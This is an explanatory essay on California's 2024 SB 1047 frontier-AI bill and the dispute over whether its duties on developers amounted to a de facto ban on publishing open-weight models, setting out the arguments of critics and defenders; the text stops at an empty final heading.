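# Would California's SB 1047 have amounted to a ban on open-weight frontier AI models?

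## What SB 1047 proposed and what a "de facto ban" would mean

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill to regulate the most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The final version would have required companies that trained such models to take reasonable care to keep them from causing or enabling a catastrophe. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

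Part of the dispute over SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Critics argued that no company could meet the bill's duties for such a model, so the bill amounted to a "de facto ban" on releasing the most capable ones. Supporters replied that the bill covered no open-weight model then in existence and required only reasonable care.

### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

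A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version that went to the governor, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

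Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, and the company can refuse a request, close an account, patch a fault or switch the model off. With an open-weight model the developer publishes the file instead. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and change it. A hospital can use such a model without sending patient records to an outside firm, and a researcher can study its internals. Someone with bad intentions can run it too, with nobody watching. ("Open source" is the more common phrase, but strictly it implies more than the weights, such as the training code. Many developers publish only the weights.)

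Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the file is easy to copy, and every copy is complete and works without any connection to the developer. The developer can later take the file off its own site, publish a safer version, or sue people who use the model in ways its licence prohibits, but none of these steps by itself disables or changes the copies other people already have. The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, either by building protections into the weights or by deciding not to publish them.

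Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, can undo protections built into the model's weights. It changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. Someone might fine-tune a model to write better legal summaries, or to answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Either is cheap because the original developer has already paid for the model's general abilities. The bill also used a broader term, "post-training modification", which covered fine-tuning, giving a model tools or data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards.

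Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data would take

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{26}$$

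operations. That is just above 10^26, the figure at which the bill's coverage began. For a sense of scale, the bill also placed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, at full speed, would need a million seconds to perform 10^26 operations, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed and would take longer.

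### What the bill required

The duties would have applied to the developer of a "covered model", meaning a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or a sufficiently large fine-tune of such a model. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before offering the model to others, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could trace the actions of the model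 and its derivatives. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to undergo an outside compliance audit every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The state Attorney General could sue over violations.

Critical harm came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
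- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, where a model working with little human supervision does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

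The California Legislature also wrote exclusions into this definition. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. Finally, it excluded harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Because that list includes "release," a catastrophe that was materially enabled by publishing the weights stayed within the definition, even if a stranger ran the copy that did the damage.

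### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows ten rounds of amendment before enrolment, five in the Senate between March and May and five in the Assembly between June and August. The changes relevant to open weights came in the Assembly.

| Version | Threshold for coverage | Standard | Reach of full shutdown | Fine-tuning |
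|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or performance comparable to a model of that size; no cost test | Reasonable assurance | Copies and derivatives, with no express limit to the developer's own | A modified copy remained a derivative of the original, however extensive the change |
| Senate version, passed 21 May | As introduced | Reasonable assurance | As introduced | As introduced |
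| Assembly amendments, 5 June, 20 June and 3 July | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Reasonable assurance | Only copies that the developer controls | By July, a fine-tune of at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a new covered model |
| Assembly amendments, 19 and 22 August | Unchanged | Reasonable care | Unchanged | The fine-tune also had to cost more than $10 million |
| Enrolled text, 3 September | As amended in August | Reasonable care | As amended in August | As amended in August |

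Three of these changes answered complaints from people who publish or build on open models. A publisher of weights could not have met a duty to shut down copies everywhere, and the summer amendments limited that duty to copies in the developer's hands. The fine-tuning rule moved responsibility for a heavily retrained model to whoever retrained it. In August the Legislature replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics read as close to a guarantee of the result, with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The same amendments dropped the proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges over statements to the state.

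Under the final, enrolled text, a copy fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million was a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and a covered model in its own right if it used more. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither, even though cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to strip a published model of its safeguards. The original developer's safety protocol still had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including cheap ones.

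The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May by 32–1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Sources disagree about the Assembly's vote on 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives it as 41–9, while the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. The final tally was 48–16. The lower figure is probably an early count, because 41 is a bare majority in the 80-member chamber and members can add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30–9.

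### The veto

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with open weights. Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objects mainly to the threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

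In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He warned generally about curtailing innovation but never mentioned open source or open weights, so the veto is not evidence that he accepted the claim that the bill amounted to a ban. A law based on his main objection could even have covered small open models that SB 1047 did not.

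In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations". The Legislature had until 30 November to override the veto and did not.

### Three meanings of "de facto ban"

A person who calls the bill a ban on open-weight frontier models may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

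The text of SB 1047 did not ban open release outright, which is a separate question from whether the bill amounted to a de facto ban. No duty in the enrolled text singled out the publication of weights. The bill prohibited releasing a model wherever an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and this applied equally to a company that sold access through its own servers. Its definition of a safety incident covered theft, escape and "inadvertent release" of weights, but not deliberate publication. The bill also reserved one of the nine seats on its supervisory board for a member of the open-source community.

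A stronger charge is that the bill set duties an open developer could not perform. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. Had it covered every copy in the world, open release would have been unlawful in practice. Other duties did not carry the same limit. The developer had to take reasonable care over safeguards for "covered model derivatives", a term that included unmodified copies, and this clause lacks the words "controlled by the developer" that appear in the clauses on cybersecurity and shutdown. Whether a developer could perform such a duty depends partly on whether engineers can build safeguards that keep working once other people have the weights. It also depends on the legal meaning of reasonable care. A developer could comply if it meant taking sensible precautions, even ones that later failed, but perhaps no publisher of weights could comply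 if it meant that the precautions had to succeed.

The remaining claim is that the bill would have deterred companies from releasing weights even if they could perform every duty. A company might decide that the risk of a ruinous lawsuit outweighed the benefits of release. To judge this claim, one would need to know not only the bill's wording but also how large the penalties and damages could be, how likely a court was to impose them, and how much of the same exposure the company already faced under existing negligence law. Evidence of how companies behave under comparable duties would also help. Deterrence could also vary by developer and by model. A firm that publishes weights to weaken its rivals may accept a legal risk that a university would not, and either might publish a modest model but withhold one that had done well on tests of bioweapons knowledge.

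If a statute forbids open release, nobody can do it lawfully, and a prudent company will not try. The converse does not hold, because a company may hold back from a lawful release, and a set of duties may be impossible to meet without any express prohibition. So the reply that the bill never forbade open models does not answer a critic who is worried about liability, and a company's reluctance to publish would not show that publication was unlawful. It is consistent to answer no to the first two claims and yes to the last, or to answer differently for different models.

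When critics attacked the shutdown duty in May, the bill did not expressly limit that duty to the developer's own copies of the model. By September it did, so anyone making the same objection needed a new argument.

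## The case that the bill would have ended open releases at the frontier

The critics' central argument did not depend on the shutdown duty. It depended on the bill's other duties, some of which reached copies that the developer no longer held. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The developer of a covered model answers for what modified copies of the model do, as well as for the original.
2. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify them cheaply and strip out the safeguards.
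3. The developer can neither monitor what people do with their copies nor recall them.
4. The developer therefore cannot show that it has prevented an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. With large penalties at stake, the developer's lawyers will advise it not to publish the weights.
6. Startups and researchers, who cannot afford to train such models themselves, lose the strongest open ones.

Few critics set out every step of this argument. The journalist Timothy B. Lee came closest in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI in late July 2024. After a week of talking to both sides, Lee thought that some of the criticism concerned provisions Wiener had already removed, but he still concluded that the bill could discourage companies from publishing large models.

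### Answering for strangers' copies

Meta had a stake in the bill because it published the weights of its Llama models, and its next generation might have crossed the bill's threshold. In June Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a letter complaining of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta objected that a developer could be liable for what someone else did with its model, according to *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by GovTech. In the same report, Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, likened the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car.

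Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, took the same view in a letter of 7 August, telling Wiener that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse downstream (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The day before, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) had written that both the person who misused a model and its original developer would be liable, and that no developer could predict every use.

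Modified copies made this responsibility much greater. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who helped invent the fine-tuning method behind modern language models, gave an example in June in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). He compared Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, with a fine-tuned version called Dolphin. Qwen's answers about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang repeated the Chinese government's position. Dolphin's answers called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the detention of an estimated one million or more people. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the time spent training Qwen 2.

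Wiener had just announced that responsibility would pass to whoever fine-tuned a model, but only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation. Turning Qwen into Dolphin took about 1/800 of that threshold, so under such a rule Qwen's developer would have been responsible for Dolphin's behaviour. Many Western users would welcome the change made in Dolphin. But the same few hours of work can stop a model from refusing to help with a cyberattack, and Howard saw no technical way to publish weights that allowed only the welcome changes.

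Monitoring would not have solved the problem either. On 8 August Mozilla (2024), maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener jointly with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. They argued that controlling what people did with open models would seriously harm users' rights, such as privacy.

### Why a developer could not show that the risk was under control

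The bill's text from 3 July to 19 August required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model and the model's derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to give assurance that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to the requirement that developers specify in advance which tests and results would be enough for covered model derivatives. A developer cannot test versions of its model that other people have yet to make.

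Lee made a related point by comparing AI models to trucks. People do many useful things with trucks, but someone can turn one into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If the law required truck makers to certify that nobody would do this, they might be unable to comply, and the law would in effect ban trucks because of a rare misuse. Lee also pointed to the benefits that such a rule would ignore. A model that helps attackers find holes in software may help defenders more, and he could not tell whether the bill allowed a company to argue that the risk was reasonable in light of the benefits.

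These comparisons are strongest as objections to a duty to guarantee the outcome. Under the July text, reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so the bill did not require a literal guarantee. Critics replied that the text did not define the phrase. The three organisations asked for a definition, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in open-source AI developers, made the same complaint in a letter of 2 August.

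Critics also doubted that the science could fill the gap. Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. Lofgren pointed out that the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, had not yet written. The July text required protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks". Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, replied in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that even leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate.

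The June text defined an AI model partly by its ability to infer, from its input, how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model, which has had its main training but no fine-tuning for a task, did not fit this definition because it only predicts missing words. A product built on a base model might fit, but would usually involve too little extra training to reach the compute threshold, so on this reading the bill covered almost nothing.

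If courts or legislators instead read the definition to include base models, Howard thought the bill would block every large open release, because developers would have to show that a model was safe before publishing it, and nobody can show this of a model that others can retrain for any purpose. An operator can add filters, monitoring and human review to a finished system, but Howard saw no equivalent for a file of weights. He proposed that the state regulate the deployment of systems rather than the release of models.

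Howard later added a note to the article saying that staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had given him information showing that the definition was a drafting error and was meant to cover systems. That weakens the first half of the dilemma, since legislators can correct a definition. The second half does not depend on the error, and it is the strictest form of the fourth step in the critics' argument.

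### From legal doubt to a decision not to publish

Ng described a hypothetical team that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely considers reasonable. A few years later, after opinion about AI has shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that those safeguards were unreasonable in hindsight. The team cannot know at release what that jury will think. The July text also required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Ng expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to hold back their most advanced products.

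Lee thought Meta's lawyers would advise it not to publish any model above the threshold. Big companies and their lawyers are cautious, he wrote, and a good lawyer will tell a client to play safe if some readings of a law carry millions of dollars in liability. Some of the bill's supporters accepted this result. Lee quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

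Andreessen Horowitz also objected to a provision that appeared to favor open source. The July text created an advisory committee on open-source AI, which could issue guidelines. The firm argued that these could only add to an open developer's burden, because the bill's general duties already set a minimum for everyone. The guidelines might not be binding, but courts often use official guidance as evidence of what is reasonable. An open developer could therefore meet every duty that applied to closed models and still be sued for departing from guidelines written only for open ones.

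Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited a decision by Meta as a precedent. In July 2024, the company chose not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the rules there.

Critics also described who would be hurt. Lofgren noted that small companies had access to advanced models only because larger ones had made them available. Li asked how universities would train computer science students without open-weight models to study. Academic researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California warned that the bill would discourage open releases and so damage research, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill. In June, a coalition of policy groups and individuals wrote that safety research would also suffer, because researchers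 who study how models work internally need the weights (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*).

### How far each claim went

The best-known prediction came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who posted on 12 July that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Other critics made weaker claims, some of them much weaker.

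| Critic | Date in 2024 | Version addressed | Predicted effect on open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy coalition (R Street Institute) | June | June | No ban on existing open models, but a gradual phasing out near the frontier |
| Howard | 17 June | 5 June | Either almost no model covered, or every large open model blocked |
| Sherman for Meta (Washington Examiner) | June | June | Unrealistic obligations; a route into the market discouraged for startups |
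| LeCun (Hetzner) | 12 July | 3 July | The end of open-source AI, in essence |
| Ng | Summer | A version with the perjury clause | Some developers hold back their most advanced products |
| Lee (Understanding AI) | Late July | 3 July | Possibly a strong proprietary tier and a much weaker open one |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | 3 July | Closed models favoured over open ones |
| Li | 6 August | 3 July | Devastation of the open-source community |
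| Lofgren (House Science Committee Democrats) | 7 August | 3 July | Developers stop releasing open models |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 8 August | 3 July | Significant harm, unless the Legislature changes the bill |
| University of California academics (CalChamber) | Early August | 3 July | A chilling effect |

LeCun's post offers no argument of its own but recommends one by Ng, whose letter makes a weaker claim. Ng called the bill an attack on open source, but predicted only that some developers would hold back. Lofgren said the "natural response from developers" to liability for other people's misuse would be to stop releasing open models. She allowed that the dangers of open models might justify such a precaution, but thought that current evidence pointed the other way. She cited a July 2024 federal report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration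 advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

In their letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the bill's goals, praised its plan for a public computing cluster and asked for specific changes, including a broader definition of open source. They did not call the bill a ban. Two of the three published open models or hosted them for others, so they knew the practical difficulties well. The three groups thought some duties might be impossible to certify responsibly, but they believed Wiener could still fix the bill if he changed its fundamental structure.

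Li and Lofgren objected partly for a different reason. They feared that the shutdown duty would deter people from building on a model, because its developer could switch it off. This concerns the people who use a model rather than the company deciding whether to publish it.

Lee's forecast depended on the cost of frontier models. If efficiency gains kept that cost below $100 million, the bill would never apply. If it rose to many billions of dollars, no company might be able to afford to give a model away, regardless of the law. He expected costs to fall in between, above the threshold but still within Meta's means, in which case the bill could determine whether the strongest models were open.

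### Which objections outlived the August amendments

After the August amendments, the warnings about prison and the request to define "reasonable assurance" no longer applied, but the rest of the argument relied on technical facts that the amendments could not change.

The amendments won over some doubters. Anthropic, which keeps its model weights private, decided that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. Most of the critics who had written about open models and commented again after the amendments still objected, though several gave different reasons.

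Lofgren wrote again on 19 August, this time with Representative Anna Eshoo. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for added flexibility and clarity but asked the Assembly not to pass the bill. They predicted that the bill would "create incentives" for developers of highly capable systems to keep them closed, a milder prediction than Lofgren had made twelve days earlier. They also said the restriction would achieve little, because someone could publish a modified model in another state and Californians could download it. Lofgren welcomed the veto in September in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

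Ng changed his argument in *The Problem With California's AI Bill*, an article for TIME on 29 August 2024. He granted that the removal of the perjury clause and the new dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad". He still compared an AI developer to a maker of electric motors, who cannot guarantee that nobody will put one in a guided bomb. But he now based his prediction about open models on the cost of compliance. He argued that companies would need lawyers and bureaucracy to comply, that free software projects could least afford them, and that fewer open models would therefore appear. The bill could have had this effect even if developers were able to obey it.

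Mozilla's new objection was narrower. The amended bill gave a state agency the job of updating the compute thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). As the bill went to the governor, Mozilla thanked Wiener for many positive changes but complained that nothing required the thresholds to change as AI proved safe. This objection concerns how many models the law might one day cover, and it does not show that developers of covered open models would be unable to comply. But Mozilla gave it only as an example and may have kept its other objections.

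LeCun still opposed the bill in September, when he joined more than 200 people in signing an *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto it on the ground that it would stifle open-source AI development. Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, also signed. Gonzalez added a comment that the bill "will kill open-source development of models". Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in his comment that open-source developers rely on models trained by large organisations, and that the bill would make it far too risky for those organisations to publish weights.

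The AI Alliance, an association founded by Meta and IBM, also held its position, declaring that the concerns it had raised in May "remain", including the burden on open-source development. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that open developers would find it essentially impossible to track the changes that others made. He thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open developers but that compliance would still be a significant burden. Li, Howard and the University of California academics all wrote before the amendments, so their statements don't show whether the new text would have satisfied them.

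On 23 August, Ben Brooks restated the full argument against the amended bill in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024). Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Brooks treated full shutdown as a problem of earlier drafts and focused on two other duties. One was to protect models against harmful misuse and modification, although the developer of an open model has little control over what others do with it. The other was to make it possible to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. Brooks likened this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

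He also objected to the kinds of harm the bill covered, though a duty limited to weapons of mass destruction might have alarmed him less. He read the text as requiring a developer to guarantee that nobody could use its model to cause $500 million in losses, even after skilled attackers had spent $10 million modifying it. Almost any digital technology can play a part in losses of that size, including messaging apps and ordinary software libraries. He argued that developers could give such a guarantee only by restricting access to the model.

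The amended bill required reasonable care rather than guarantees, and much of Brooks's case depends on how much the two would differ in practice. He argued that a jury would decide this, and only at trial. Until then, he expected the uncertainty to mean that "few, if any, developers choose to release open models". He also expected the effect to spread as training budgets grew and harmless models crossed the threshold. Brooks conceded that nothing in the bill expressly prohibited open technology, but he saw this as a fault, arguing that an indirect restriction attracts less scrutiny than an explicit one.

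## The case that open models could have complied

Wiener denied the claim by Brooks and others that the bill would indirectly ban open models. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated 20 May, he asked whether the bill banned open source and answered "Absolutely not". On 1 July he wrote to two opponents of the bill, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In that letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he called it false that the bill would "effectively ban open source releases".

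The bill's other defenders included the advocacy groups that sponsored it, the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee, and Mowshowitz. They could concede that strangers can cheaply strip a published model of its safeguards, because they disputed other steps in the critics' argument.

### Models the bill did not yet cover

Wiener answered critics' prediction that startups and researchers would lose the strongest open models by saying that nobody would lose a model they already had. In May he wrote that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements at all". Only the company that trained the original model would have duties, and only if the model was more powerful than any then in existence. In July he added that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations in training.

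In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. Five weeks later, Meta released Llama 3.1. Its largest version used more than a third of the threshold amount, according to Understanding AI, but that was still too little for the bill to cover it.

Wiener's point therefore addresses the fear that SB 1047 would take Llama 3 away from a startup already using it, but not the predictions by LeCun, Lofgren and Lee about what companies would do with later models. Wiener wrote the bill for future models, and the fact that it spared existing ones does not show how it would have treated the first open model above the threshold.

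In the May letter he also argued that even the next generation of frontier models probably would not have the hazardous capabilities the bill addressed, and that perhaps no model ever would. A developer whose tests found no sign of them would be "in the clear". The sponsors made the same point in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a set of questions and answers about an earlier version of the bill. They wrote that a developer could open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests and reasonably determined that the model lacked "specific, highly hazardous capabilities".

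This matters more to the question of a ban than the number of existing models, because it means a covered model could still be lawful to publish. But the permission was conditional. The sponsors' guide to the August text, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, explains that the tests had to account for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous. A model that was harmless only because it was trained to refuse harmful requests might not pass.

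### Care rather than a guarantee

The bill's defenders also thought critics exaggerated what a developer had to show when they argued that no open developer could prove it had prevented an unreasonable risk. Wiener wrote in May that developers would have to "mitigate (not eliminate)" catastrophic risk, and that reducing it to zero would be impossible. Ari Kagan, who represented one of the sponsors at a town hall with Wiener, said the necessary precautions would be "proportional to the amount of risk", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. After the August amendments, the sponsors described reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation.

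Mowshowitz took this argument furthest in his *Guide to SB 1047*, written after the August amendments. He argued that developers would not have to take unreasonable precautions. For the duty to make a model's actions traceable, one of the two duties Brooks objected to most, he thought imperfect tracing would be enough if a reasonable person would do no more. He also wrote that reasonable care "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits". If so, Meta could have defended a release by pointing to the model's value to people who protect computer systems, which Lee had doubted.

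Mowshowitz admitted that "reasonable" ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide it means. Ng and Brooks had said much the same and saw it as a reason for developers to hold back, but Mowshowitz thought anyone who might be sued for negligence is normally in that position. The alternatives he could think of were liability for any harm regardless of care, or a government checklist, and he considered both worse for developers.

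Wiener usually answered doubts about whether the necessary tests existed by saying that the large AI companies, including Meta, had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul to do this kind of testing. Lofgren had objected that the federal guidance was unwritten. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), sent on 11 August, Wiener conceded that the final version was not out but pointed to a detailed draft from July. He argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, added that the bill did not require developers to follow the federal guidance.

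None of this explains what the developer of an open model should do about modified copies. In a Lawfare podcast, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier asked Wiener how a laboratory that published a model as capable as Llama 3.1 could give reasonable assurance that a bad actor abroad would not modify a copy, by less than the fine-tuning threshold, and use it to cause a critical harm. Wiener said he was "not a technologist" and that Frazier should ask an expert in testing. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and noted that Meta said it was already testing its models. Frazier then asked whether he would consider an amendment if such assurance proved infeasible for some open models. Wiener replied that his door had been open for a year and a half.

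Red teaming can give a developer good reason to think that a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, even after testers have retrained it. But if the testers find that the model can help, the developer has no way to stop someone who has the weights from using it for that purpose. Wiener's answer therefore works only for models that turn out to be harmless.

### Copies in other people's hands

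Wiener most often replied to concerns about open models by saying that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. In May he called this provision "more friendly" to open-source developers than to closed ones, because their duty to be able to shut a model down ended once they had published it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", since downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that one phrase in the June definition remained ambiguous until August, but the Legislature finally wrote the defenders' reading into the text. That answers Li and Lofgren's fear that a developer could switch off models on which other people had built their products.

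Mowshowitz read the text the same way but was less comfortable with it. He called the limit a special exemption for open models. If one proved dangerous, nobody could shut down every copy, which he thought might be a serious security problem for the world.

Wiener sometimes cited the shutdown amendment in response to objections it did not address. In his letter of 1 July, he responded to his opponents' complaint that the shutdown duty and the safety tests might amount to a ban on open-source AI. He cited the limit on the shutdown duty, the advisory council on open-source AI and the open-source seat on the supervisory board, but did not say how an open developer would pass the safety evaluation. In a July interview for Vox, Kelsey Piper (2024) raised the worry that fear of liability would make companies like Meta far too cautious about releases. He again cited the shutdown amendment, along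 with the rule on fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning rule is relevant to the complaint that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did. Wiener told Piper that once a model is changed significantly enough, it in effect becomes a new model, and the original developer is no longer liable for it. Under the August text, Gandhi noted, this required more than $10 million of fine-tuning.

That would protect Meta if another large company heavily retrained one of its models, but it would not help with the cheap modifications that worried critics most. Brookings estimated that removing the safeguards from leading open models took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Mowshowitz read the August text as leaving the original developer responsible for every fine-tune costing less than $10 million.

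The staff of the privacy committee, who thought the bill's requirements "not onerous", had noticed this problem in June. They wrote that the version before them made the original developer responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of its model through any amount of fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original training compute, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." They based this doubt on how little data fine-tuning needs. According to a leak that they treated as roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the original training data.

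The committee's solution was to let a state agency revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much retraining makes a safe model unsafe. The August amendments weakened that solution by adding the $10 million minimum, which the agency could not change. The agency could therefore never have shifted responsibility for a fine-tune costing less than that from the model's publisher to the person who made it. The minimum protected small developers who build on open models, but disadvantaged the companies that publish them.

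The defenders' other answer, which also applied to cheap modifications, was that the bill excluded harms that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would in practice often ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. Mowshowitz added that the developer must have failed to take reasonable care. A developer would not be liable merely because someone had fine-tuned its model and done damage with it. On this reading, the bill was much narrower than Midha's comparison with carmakers suggested. When Piper mentioned a similar comparison with engine makers, Wiener said that people can already sue an engine maker if its negligent design contributed to a crash.

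### Liability that already existed

Wiener argued that Meta's lawyers had reason to be cautious with or without SB 1047, because people could already sue. He was replying to the prediction that legal advice would end open releases. He wrote in May that existing law already required AI developers to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage, whatever the size of the model. Anyone harmed could sue under existing law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. He had turned down proposals for a licensing system, automatic liability and lawsuits by members of the public. He also thought the bill was clearer than existing law about what care developers had to take.

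Mowshowitz replied to critics that "either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal." In his view, the bill could not threaten any legitimate business, because a careless release of a dangerous model was already negligent and a careful one would stay lawful.

Brookings concluded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury would find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but that this would matter only where existing law did not already impose a similar standard.

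Mowshowitz's account of the bill's benefits weakens his dilemma. He expected that published safety plans, outside audits and the Attorney General's power to sue would make it harder for a careless company to escape the consequences. A company deciding whether to publish weights will consider how likely it is to be sued and lose, as well as whether the release is lawful. The bill could therefore have affected that decision even if it did not change the standard of care.

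Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz had cited Meta's decision to withhold models in Europe. GovTech reported that Wiener called his bill "so much more narrow" than the European law. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, said afterwards that he still disagreed. A narrower law would cover fewer models, but companies might still withhold the ones it covered.

### Anthropic's assessment

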